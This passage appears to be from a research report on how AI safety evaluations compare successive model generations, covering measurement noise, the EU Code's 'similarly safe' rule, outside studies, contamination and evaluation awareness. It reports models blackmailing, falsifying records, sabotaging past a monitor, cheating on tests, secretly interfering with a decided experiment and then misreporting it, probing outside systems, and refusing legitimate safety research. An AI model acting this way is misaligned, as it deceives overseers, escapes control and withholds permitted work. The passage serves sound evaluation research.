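The errors add up in this way only if developers measure the older model again for each comparison. If every card reused the score from the previous one, each intermediate score would be added once and subtracted once, so its error would cancel out and only the errors in the first and last scores would remain. But reusing scores is valid only when the test, grader and harness stay the same. When they change, the same model has two scores, as Opus 4.8 did in May and July, and the difference between them doesn't cancel out.

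Anthropic's results include a rough check on the size of random errors. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards, so any difference between their results should be mostly noise. On the main set of harmful requests, their harmless-response rates were 96.94% and 97.09%, a gap of only 0.15 points. In long conversations about elections, they responded appropriately 88% and 93% of the time. A five-point change between two releases on that test might therefore be only noise, and ten such comparisons in a row would be nearly useless for measuring a slow trend.

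Errors that always favor the newer model are worse, because they don't cancel at all. A bias of half a point per release adds up to five points after ten releases. The way developers choose test cases can easily produce such a bias. Suppose every model fails 10% of all possible cases, but each fails different ones. A developer builds a test in which half the cases are ones the current model failed and the other half are random. The current model fails 55% of this test. Its successor passes the first half and fails a tenth of the random half, so it fails 5% of the test. If the developer builds a new test this way for each release, every card shows the failure rate dropping from 55% to 5%, while the true rate stays at 10%.

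Real suites are less extreme than this, and successive models often share weaknesses. But OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. A fair long-run comparison would need cases chosen without regard to which models fail them, or failures collected equally from all the models compared.

Both kinds of error stop growing if developers compare every new model with the same early model, using test cases that weren't drawn from either model's failures. With a fixed reference, the tenth comparison is about as precise as the first. But someone must still be able to run the reference model, because each new test has to be run on it too.

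### The EU's "similarly safe" rule

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies a reason to compare new models with a designated earlier one. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. An appendix to that chapter allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

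Companies benefit when a model qualifies for the lighter treatment. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for that model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says they can also skip the independent external testing that the Code otherwise requires.

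A model can become a safe reference if it was on the market before the safety chapter came out in July 2025, or if the company has completed a full assessment of it, judged its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. In both cases, the company must also know the model in detail and have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

To count as similarly safe, a new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

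- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- On relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, all of its scores are no higher than the reference model's, within "a negligible margin of error".
- The company knows of no difference between the models, including in their behavioral tendencies and safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

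The rule partly prevents small differences between successive models from adding up. Suppose model A is a safe reference and model B qualifies as similarly safe. On the most natural reading of the rule, B can't then serve as a reference for model C, because B skipped parts of the full assessment. To get the same treatment for C, the company has to compare it with A or with another model that has passed a full assessment. Samwald and colleagues also specify that "model" in these comparisons means a single version, which stops a company from quietly updating the reference.

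But the reference can change whenever the company completes another full assessment. Suppose it assesses a much more capable model D and judges the risk acceptable. D can then be the reference for model E, even if D is more dangerous than A, because the company judges D against the criteria for acceptable risk in its own safety framework, not against A. The company can also revise those criteria, although it has to record how and why it changed the framework.

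The second condition also makes the rule a poor guide to misbehavior. It requires scores to be no higher than the reference model's, which makes sense for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws. A new flagship model will usually score higher on such tests and fail to qualify, although the Code lets companies disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The rule probably suits smaller or specialized models best. A rise in deception or cheating matters mainly under the third condition, and only if it would materially increase one of the large-scale risks that the Code covers.

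That condition depends on what the company knows. A company that has never run the same deception test on both models may know of no difference between them. Samwald and colleagues address this by requiring a sufficiently wide safety margin when information about the reference model is missing or measurements are uncertain. They don't give a figure for the margin.

Under the Code, if a model loses its status as a safe reference, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the company has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. Withdrawing a model from the market doesn't by itself end that status, so a withdrawn model could apparently remain the reference for years. The company would still need to run it on current benchmarks, because tests under the Code are supposed to keep up with the state of the art.

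Companies that follow the Code must also keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The longest dated comparison in the table above covers only seven months. If the records include full transcripts as well as scores, a company could regrade the transcripts with a later judge, much as Anthropic appears to have done with its training episodes.

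## What do studies find when successive models take the same test?

Developers choose which tests and earlier models to include in their own comparisons. Four outside studies, published or updated in 2026, provide a check on those comparisons. Three gave older and newer models the same test items, and one used the same procedure to write new items for each model. All four found models that did worse than their predecessors on at least some measures, but the size and sometimes the direction of the change depended on how the researchers graded the responses.

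### Where harm begins

For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) collected 82,256 human ratings of responses from two generations of models. Twenty-six experienced testers wrote 726 prompts meant to get a model to help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half the prompts include an image, and each of these has a text-only counterpart. In the first phase, the team ran the prompts on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. In the second, it used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Raters who didn't know which model they were judging scored each response from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

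The published misbehavior rate is in effect the share of ratings above 1. It rose from 19% to 27% for GPT and from 9% to 19% for Claude, but fell from 62% to 55% for Pixtral and from 39% to 34% for Qwen.

The results change if only moderate or worse harm is included. The rates in the table are recalculated from the published counts of each rating, which give 11% rather than 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The table also shows how often the model gave a generic refusal, such as "I can't help with that".

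| Older and newer model | Mildly harmful or worse | Moderately harmful or worse | Generic refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15% → 13% | 63% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 11% → 19% | 6% → 8% | 13% → 1% |
| Pixtral 12B, Large | 62% → 55% | 53% → 43% | 2% → 1% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 27% | 31% → 40% |

Claude's rate rises under both definitions, but GPT's rises under one and falls under the other. Raters gave GPT-5 more "mildly harmful" ratings than GPT-4o (14% compared with 4%) but fewer "extremely harmful" ones (1.4% compared with 5.2%).

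The refusals suggest a reason. GPT-4o refused most of the prompts with images, and GPT-5 almost never gave a generic refusal to anything. A refusal automatically counts as harmless, whereas a longer answer gives raters something to object to. The whole of GPT's rise came from the image prompts, where the rate went from 9% to 27%. On text-only prompts it fell slightly, from 30% to 26%. (The article's main text gives GPT-4o only 4% on text-only prompts, which would turn this fall into a large rise, but the rating counts support the 30% in the appendix.)

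The raters also changed between phases, with 17 people rating the first set of responses and 12 rating the second. One of the statistical models includes 29 raters, so the two groups apparently did not overlap. If the second group was slightly more willing to call an answer mildly harmful, the newer models would look worse for that reason alone. Raters also agreed much less about GPT-5 than about GPT-4o. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.28 for GPT-5 and 0.94 for GPT-4o, and most disagreements were between neighboring ratings.

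A second group of raters that was uniformly stricter can't explain why GPT and Claude rose while Pixtral and Qwen fell. The difference between the families is therefore stronger evidence than the rise or fall of any one family. The team could have compared the two groups of raters directly by having the second group score a few hundred saved responses from the first phase.

### Agents with a target to meet

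*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents break rules to reach a performance target. In one of its 40 scenarios, an agent has to recruit 50 participants for a clinical trial. The database holds 55 patients, but only 30 are eligible, because the other 25 have a lab result just above the limit. The agent can invite the 30 and miss the quota, or falsify the records. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed without evidence that the 25 results were data entry errors and overwrote them.

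Each scenario has two versions. In one, the agent has instructions that it must reach the target, and in the other, it learns only that a lot depends on reaching it. That gives 80 runs per model. Four AI judges score each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as misbehavior. Li and colleagues have since updated the study with models from 2026 and run predecessors from nine product families on the same scenarios.

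| Older and newer model | Older | Newer | Change in points (95% interval) | Change in mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1, 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (11.3 to 34.8) | +1.01 |
| GPT-5.1, 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (4.9 to 26.2) | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B, Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to 21.2) | −0.09 |
| Kimi K2 0905, K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to 15.0) | −0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) | −0.06 |
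| GLM-4.6, 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to 9.3) | −1.04 |
| MiniMax-M2, M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to 1.8) | −0.32 |
| Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to 9.6) | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to 2.3) | −0.52 |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but that count gives a one-point change the same weight as a 20-point change. Only the intervals for Grok and GPT exclude zero. For the other seven families, the test is too small to show whether the rate changed.

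On mean severity, Grok is clearly worse; GLM, MiniMax and Gemini are clearly better; and GPT's rise could be chance. The rates from the same runs, by contrast, show two clear deteriorations and no clear improvement.

GPT's result is also less certain than Grok's. GPT's misbehavior rose from 5 runs to 17, out of about 80 each. Making nine comparisons raises the odds that at least one will look significant by chance. By a rough calculation, a standard correction for this would leave Grok's rise clearly significant and GPT's borderline.

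The judging may also have slightly favored the two older models. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 were also judges, and Li and colleagues left out each judge's verdict on its own runs, but they apparently used all four judges for the predecessors. The exclusion was sensible, since three of GPT-5.5's runs and three of Grok 4.20's would have passed if the models had helped judge themselves. But the older and newer models were therefore judged by different panels. With the full panel for both, the rises would remain, at about 11 points for GPT and 19 for Grok.

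In 96.5% of runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the agent had misbehaved, though no person checked their verdicts. Li and colleagues say the test can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

### How far scores move between releases

With small open-weight models, researchers can compare more than two generations. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive releases from each of four model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), all with at most 12 billion parameters. The five tests cover common misconceptions, social stereotypes (two tests), toxic statements about groups, and the ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous. Every model answered the same 200 items per test, in three wordings. Higher scores are better.

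With two steps per family and five tests, there are 40 changes to measure. Their average size, ignoring direction, was 8.0 points. The team also simulated the changes that chance alone would produce if each family's true score stayed the same. These averaged 2.2 points, so the observed changes were 3.6 times as large. The simulation isn't an exact significance test because it doesn't account for every model answering the same questions. Dropping any one test or family left the average observed change between 6.4 and 9.4 points.

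Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were for the worse, but the published scores show that many of these declines were small. Of the 15 changes of 5 points or less, 12 were declines, while 18 of the 25 larger changes were improvements. The average change was a gain of about 2.3 points.

On BBQ, one of the tests of stereotypes, Qwen's score rose from 40.7% for the first release to 65.0% for the second, then fell to 43.0% for the third. A comparison of only the first and third releases would show a change of just 2.3 points. The third release also scored lower than the second on all four other tests. On the misconceptions test, for example, the score fell from 51.3% to 24.7%.

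It is harder to tell whether Qwen became less truthful. The harness cut off every answer after 64 tokens (pieces of words), and for one of the three wordings it took the last option letter in the answer as the model's choice. A newer model that gives longer explanations could lose points as a result. Fan and colleagues kept only the totals for these runs, so nobody can check which items Qwen got wrong.

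The tests also don't measure misbehavior directly. Fan and colleagues changed the format of four of the five so that chat models could answer them. In the two safety tests, the model classifies a statement or a request, and nobody observes what it would do. The study offers the modest, well-supported advice that people should apply a score only to the exact version of the model tested, not to the next release.

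### Fixed items and a fixed procedure

These three studies used fixed items, so every model answered the same questions. This measures how models handle a particular set of cases. The alternative is a fixed procedure, in which the attacker, its budget and the grader stay the same but the attacker writes new prompts for each model. This measures how easily the same amount of effort can find failures in each model.

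Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used both approaches on four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. An automated search started from 400 harmful requests in a public benchmark, varied their wording and presentation, and kept whatever worked best on the model being tested. Each search repeated this for 200 rounds, and Mitra ran three searches per model. A small AI judge counted an attack as successful only if the model complied and its answer was harmful. For comparison, Mitra also gave each model the original 400 requests once, unaltered.

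| Gemma generation | New prompts for each model | The same 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 billion parameters) | 21.3% | 5.2% |
| 2 (9 billion) | 19.0% | 5.2% |
| 3 (12 billion) | 33.7% | 11.3% |
| 4 (31 billion) | 12.3% | 4.6% |

Both methods, including the one that uses 400 fixed prompts, show a rise at Gemma 3 and then a fall, although Mitra argues that static benchmarks would miss this pattern entirely.

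The fixed prompts arguably show the difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 more convincingly than the search does. In the search, all three Gemma 3 results were higher than all three Gemma 2 results. But there are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so a complete separation in either direction would occur by chance 10% of the time. Mitra therefore doesn't claim statistical significance. On the fixed prompts, each rate is based on 400 separate answers, so the gap between 5.2% and 11.3% is about three standard errors.

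The methods' results differ more on the change from the first generation to the last. Gemma 4's rate is 9 points lower than Gemma 1's in the search but almost the same on the fixed prompts. Both results can be right, because a model can respond to plain requests much as an earlier version did and still be better at resisting an attacker that adapts.

A further experiment shows that results on fixed items can depend on which model the items were developed against. Mitra replayed the prompts that the search had developed against one generation on the others. Prompts developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, which looks like a fourteenfold improvement. But prompts developed against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time on Gemma 4 and at most 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. A benchmark built from the second set would make Gemma 3 look safer,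 although Gemma 4 did better in both columns of the table.

OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has the same problem. Applying a fixed attack procedure directly to every model avoids it. The 400 original requests also largely avoid it, because nobody chose them for their effect on one generation of Gemma.

The fixed procedure's results vary a lot from run to run, ranging from 9.7% to 30.6% across three runs on Gemma 2. It also needs a working model that can answer about 10,000 prompts per run, each depending on which earlier prompts worked. Researchers who invent a better search can't run it on a retired model, though they can still regrade the model's saved answers to fixed items.

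Neither approach helps if the grader is unreliable or its definition of success changes. When a larger AI model reviewed 46 responses that Mitra's judge had labeled harmful, it labeled only 34 of them harmful. In the first version of the study, from June 2026, Mitra counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which gave Gemma 3 a rate of 68.7%. The November version changed the definition but kept the name, and gives a rate of 33.7%. Gemma 3 was the worst of the four generations and Gemma 4 the best under both definitions, but a reader who compared Gemma 3's figures across the two versions would think that its rate had halved.

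### Opposite results for the same model

Fan et al. and Mitra tested the same releases of Gemma 1, 2 and 3, so their results can be compared. Between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, the BBQ score more than doubled, from 30.3% to 65.0%. Two of the other four scores rose, one fell by less than a point, and the misconceptions score fell by 5.5 points. The share of the 400 harmful requests that got a harmful answer also more than doubled between the same two releases.

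A developer could therefore call Gemma 3 an improvement and cite accurate results from several tests. Readers would learn that harmful answers had increased only if the developer's summary included a test that measured them. The strongest reason for outsiders to run their own fixed tests is that they can catch a reversal the summary leaves out.

The choice of cases matters just as much within a single test. In two of the scenarios in Li and colleagues' benchmark, an agent is given experimental data that falls short of a statistical threshold. The models misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the agent was preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was applying to renew a research grant. A test with more scenarios like the first would give much higher rates and could easily rank the models differently.

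All four studies stress that safety doesn't improve steadily from one generation to the next. Their data support this, but chance alone would often produce the same pattern. Among three unrelated scores, the second would be the highest or lowest two times out of three. In Fan and colleagues' data, the direction changed between the first and second steps in 11 of 20 cases, slightly less often than chance would predict. With four unrelated scores, only 1 order in 12 is a steady rise or a steady fall. The informative results are the changes that are large compared with chance variation, such as Grok's rise of 22.8 points or the doubling at Gemma 3 on fixed prompts.

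The studies also can't be joined into one long series. Ford and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, and Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.5. No test compares GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, and the two studies measure different things, so their results can't be combined into a trend from 2024 to 2026. For Claude, one study covers Sonnet models and the other Opus models. The longest series, for Gemma, covers about two years, and none of the closed models dates from before 2024.

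### Which comparisons outsiders can still repeat

Each comparison required someone to run the older model before it became unavailable. The table shows the models' availability on the developers' own services in early December 2026.

| Models compared | First to become unavailable | Repeatable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | Sonnet 3.5, October 28, 2025 | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, March 9, 2026 | No |
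| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | Grok 4.1, May 15, 2026 | No |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | GPT-5, December 11, 2026 | For a few more days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | Opus 4.5, January 22, 2027 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.1, April 1, 2027 | Yes |
| Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma (12 models) | None | Yes |
| Gemma 1 to 4 | None | Yes |

The two Claude Sonnet models were available together for only about four weeks. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, and Anthropic retired Sonnet 3.5 on October 28. Ford and colleagues didn't depend on that overlap, because they had tested the older model in their first phase and kept the prompts. However, they list it only as "Claude 3.5", which could mean either of Sonnet 3.5's two snapshots.

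Grok changed more than any other closed model, but this is one of the changes that outsiders can no longer check by running both models again. According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, requests for the retired "Fast" versions of Grok 4.1 that xAI offered to developers now go to Grok 4.3. An old test script would therefore run without an error and record Grok 4.3's behavior under Grok 4.1's name.

Li and colleagues have published their agents' transcripts and the judges' verdicts, so others can at least regrade what Grok 4.1 did. They probably relied on saved transcripts too, because Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, before one of the judges, Claude Opus 4.7, came out in April.

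The Claude Opus comparison is still possible, but under slightly different conditions. Li and colleagues report running every model at a temperature of zero. Anthropic's own API rejects that setting for Opus 4.7, so a team repeating the test through it would have to rerun both models at the default temperature.

Cost is a smaller obstacle to repeating these tests than access to the models. Li and colleagues put the cost of running and judging all 21 models at roughly $1,500 to $2,500. Mitra's study took about 60 hours of computing on two graphics processors, and both the tested models and the judge are open-weight, so another team can rerun the models, the attacks and the grading. Fan and colleagues recorded the exact revision of each of their 12 models. Anyone can download Qwen's third release and ask it the questions again to see which ones it got wrong.

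## Does an unchanged test keep measuring the same thing?

The most serious objection to relying on frozen test suites is that the same questions can measure different things in old and new models. Besides differing in how readily it misbehaves, a later model may have been trained on text about the test, may recognize that it is being tested, or may be able to do things an earlier model couldn't.

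### Measurement invariance

Psychometrics, the science of testing people, has a name for the property that a frozen suite needs. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the underlying trait have the same chance of each result, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that AI needs its own tests instead of ones written for humans, gives the standard definition:

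F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the result on an item, ξ is the trait, y is a person's level of it, g is the group, and F is the distribution of results. The equation holds if learning someone's group doesn't help us predict their result once we know their level of the trait.

For AI models, the group can be the generation and the trait can be a tendency such as deceiving users under pressure. Suppose a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 would each deceive users in 20% of comparable real situations. An invariant test gives both the same misbehavior rate. If the older model deceives in 20% of test cases but the newer one recognizes the test and deceives in only 2%, the test isn't invariant, and it shows a tenfold improvement even though both models would deceive real users equally often.

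*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires invariance for comparisons between different architectures, but treats a comparison between versions of a model as a question of stability instead. That approach suits a minor update, but successive generations often differ in training data and safety training, so comparing them is closer to comparing two populations than to testing one person twice.

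To find faulty test items, psychometricians match members of two groups on the trait being measured, usually by their scores on the rest of the test, and check whether an item still gives different results for the two groups. Item-level data now exist for AI safety tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models of individual items to results from eight benchmarks and 192 AI models, and could use them to detect crude attempts to underperform.

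Matching is the hard part. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, avoided the classical method because language affects a model's performance on the whole test, which leaves no neutral basis for matching. Comparing generations of models poses the same difficulty. If a new model recognizes every item as a test, its misbehavior rate may fall on all of them, just as it would if the model had improved. Item statistics can identify a few odd items, but detecting a shift across the whole suite requires evidence from outside it.

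### Contamination

Once testers publish a test, later models may train on its items or on articles about them. Anthropic's blackmail test, published in 2025, is a well-known case. The model works as an assistant at a fictional company and reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In results that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of 100 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%. Models from three other companies did so in 79% or 80%.

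Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 can't have learned about the scenario in their initial training, which ended before Anthropic published it. Claude Fable 5.1, whose knowledge Anthropic says extends to June 2026, may have been trained on a lot of text about it. That could raise or lower the rate, since the model might have learned that this is a famous test, or that AIs resort to blackmail in this kind of story.

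Developers can have a similar effect without using the test's own items by training a model on scenarios that resemble them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The team generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger training set lowered it to about 1%.

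This training did not reduce misbehavior in a broader automated audit. A different training set, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, was equally effective on the original scenarios with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model trained on it also did better in the audit. Two versions of one model can therefore score nearly the same on a test but behave differently elsewhere, which is direct experimental evidence that invariance can fail.

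The problem also affects released models. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only ones that Anthropic trained on scenarios like these. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorts to blackmail, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the blackmail test without that training. Their results on that test are nearly the same, even though Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

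*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety filters on prompts from public benchmarks and on newly written prompts, and reported a 57.2% drop in performance on the new ones. A plausible cause is that the filters' training data included the public prompts, though the new prompts may also have been harder.

### Evaluation awareness

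Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers can count how often a model raises the possibility unprompted, or ask it to tell tests from real use, and the two measures can disagree. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that an early snapshot of the model mentioned being in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. But when asked directly, the snapshot was about as good as earlier models at identifying tests.

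*Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the policy institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned them in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who counted only the mentions would conclude that awareness had fallen. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that mentions had risen again, with Claude Sonnet 5 well above earlier models.

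To find out whether recognizing a test changes Sonnet 4.5's behavior, Anthropic's researchers chose 14 patterns of the model's internal activity that seemed related to this recognition, such as one for "fake or suspicious content". They suppressed the patterns one at a time while the model worked through scenarios meant to elicit misbehavior.

| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Its misbehavior rate | Its rate with recognition suppressed | Sonnet 4's rate |
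|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic temptations (100) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Recognition could explain most of the improvement over Sonnet 4 on the synthetic temptations, because 9 failures in 100 and 11 in 100 are statistically indistinguishable. It could explain very little of the improvement on research sabotage. The 8–9% figure probably overstates the typical effect, since it is the worst result among the 14 patterns, most of which gave 5% or less.

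Suppressing ten random patterns caused no misbehavior, so the results don't seem to come from just any disturbance to the model. But Anthropic can't rule out that some of the 14 patterns combine test recognition with ethical behavior, and the suppression may have impaired the model's reasoning.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that awareness of being tested isn't the main reason for that model's better scores, since it also improved on items that could easily have come from real use. This is a good argument, although a model might notice cues that people miss. Tests of cheating on tasks may be less affected by such awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its environments, but warns that they may recognize a test without saying so.

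In *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But suspecting a test doesn't always improve behavior. In one episode, a model reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with a hazardous step. Artificial tests can also exaggerate misbehavior. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage by Google's Gemini agents to almost nothing.

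*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### What the older model could not do

An early model may look safe because it wasn't capable of the harmful act. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 could produce harmful content, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 could not. A low rate of harmful answers from GPT-2 on a weapon-design test would not measure its willingness to help.

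Differences in ability also matter between models released only months apart. In SHADE-Arena, testers tell a model to complete a harmful task alongside an ordinary one without alerting a monitor. When the monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 4.1, the previous best. Anthropic attributes the gain mainly to better use of tools. Two models equally willing to commit sabotage could therefore succeed at quite different rates.

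Lack of ability can also make an early model look worse, because a model that can't solve a task honestly may be more likely to cheat. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* compares cheating rates on ordinary coding tasks with those on impossible ones.

| Coding test | Haiku 3.5 cheated | Haiku 4.5 cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult tasks that tempted earlier models to cheat | 60% | 6% |
| Impossible tasks, minimal instructions | 33% | 30% |
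| Impossible tasks, instructions not to cheat | 5% | 23% |

The newer model cheated a tenth as often on the difficult tasks, but about as often on the impossible ones, which no amount of skill can solve honestly. Much of the improvement on the difficult tasks may therefore come from better coding. When told not to cheat, the newer model cheated more than four times as often as its predecessor. Haiku 3.5's 5% may also partly reflect low ability, if it gave up sooner or failed to find a way to cheat, but the card doesn't show whether either happened.

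The effects of capability and awareness can combine. Let *c* be the chance that a model can carry out a harmful act, *a* the chance that it recognizes the test, and *p* and *q* its willingness to act with and without that recognition. Its measured misbehavior rate is then roughly

r = c × [a × p + (1 − a) × q]

Suppose an old model never recognizes the test, is willing to act harmfully 40% of the time, and is capable of doing so 30% of the time. Its rate of harmful acts on the test is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. A new model is always capable, and it is also willing 40% of the time when it doesn't recognize a test. But it recognizes this one 80% of the time, and then it is willing only 2% of the time. Its rate on the test is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 9.6%. The measured rate falls slightly, even though the rate when the models don't suspect a test has risen from 12% to 40%.

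### New kinds of misbehavior

An old suite can also miss kinds of misbehavior that its designers didn't foresee. Anthropic's older training environments, for example, gave models few chances to misuse credentials. Yu and colleagues classify 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed as covering only predefined, known risks, and only 72 make clear which risks they leave out.

Some of the gaps are discovered by accident. The UK AI Security Institute once misconfigured a hacking test, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside internet service and attempting to reach the institute's own testing systems from there. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A test that allows only text replies could not have recorded such an attempt.

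In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures beyond the blackmail scenario. In one simulation, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment, but its human colleagues have decided to go ahead anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one case, it replaced essential data with zeros and then reported that the experiment had run normally. Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the older scenarios, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by testing it on these two models, so the rates probably overstate how often they interfere compared with other models. Even so, the Opus 4.5 result shows that a model that scores 0% on the older scenarios can still act without permission in this one.

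New tests don't guarantee full coverage either. In a 2026 review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said that it is still hard to reliably identify the most concerning behaviors before release.

### When the standard changes

People may also change their minds about whether an act is wrong. Testers can regrade old transcripts under a new definition, but they have to say which definition they used. The table shows how much this matters in the simulated experiment by comparing results under two standards for the same 20 runs per model.

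| Model | Any unauthorized interference | Secret interference only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 55% |

Claude's misbehavior rose, fell sharply and perhaps rose again under the broader standard, but it never occurred under the narrower one. Someone who thinks an agent may openly stop an experiment it considers unethical will prefer the narrower standard, while someone who thinks people should make such decisions will prefer the broader one.

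Refusals raise a similar question. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. But Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in that research. A sabotage test can count those refusals as safe behavior, while a test of whether models help with legitimate safety work would count them as failures.

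A long-run comparison needs to judge every model by the same standard, because judging each model by the standard of its own time only shows whether it met the expectations of that time. Using today's standard shows whether models have improved by current values. If the choice is controversial, testers can publish the results of both methods. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how their models should behave, and a grader can cite a dated version of one as the standard. Google has no comparable document for Gemini, according to Lynch and colleagues.

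Regrading also works only if the transcripts contain the necessary evidence. To tell secret interference from open interference, a grader needs to see both the agent's actions and what it told the team.

### A score of zero on the blackmail test

Sonnet 4.5's results show how hard a near-zero rate can be to interpret. Anthropic ran the model on about 52,000 prompts from an expanded version of the blackmail suite, and it took a deceptive action twice. With so many runs, chance is not a concern. But the prompts are variations on a few scenarios, so the result is much weaker evidence about other situations than one might expect from the number of prompts. The table lists possible explanations for such a result and ways to test them.

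| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is less inclined to misbehave in general | Realistic, unpublished scenarios of many kinds | Its rate is low there too |
| It learned the published scenario | The same scenario with new names, details and wording | Its rate rises on the rewritten version |
| The developer trained it on similar scenarios | Unpublished scenarios with a different structure | Its rate stays low on the rewritten version but is higher on these |
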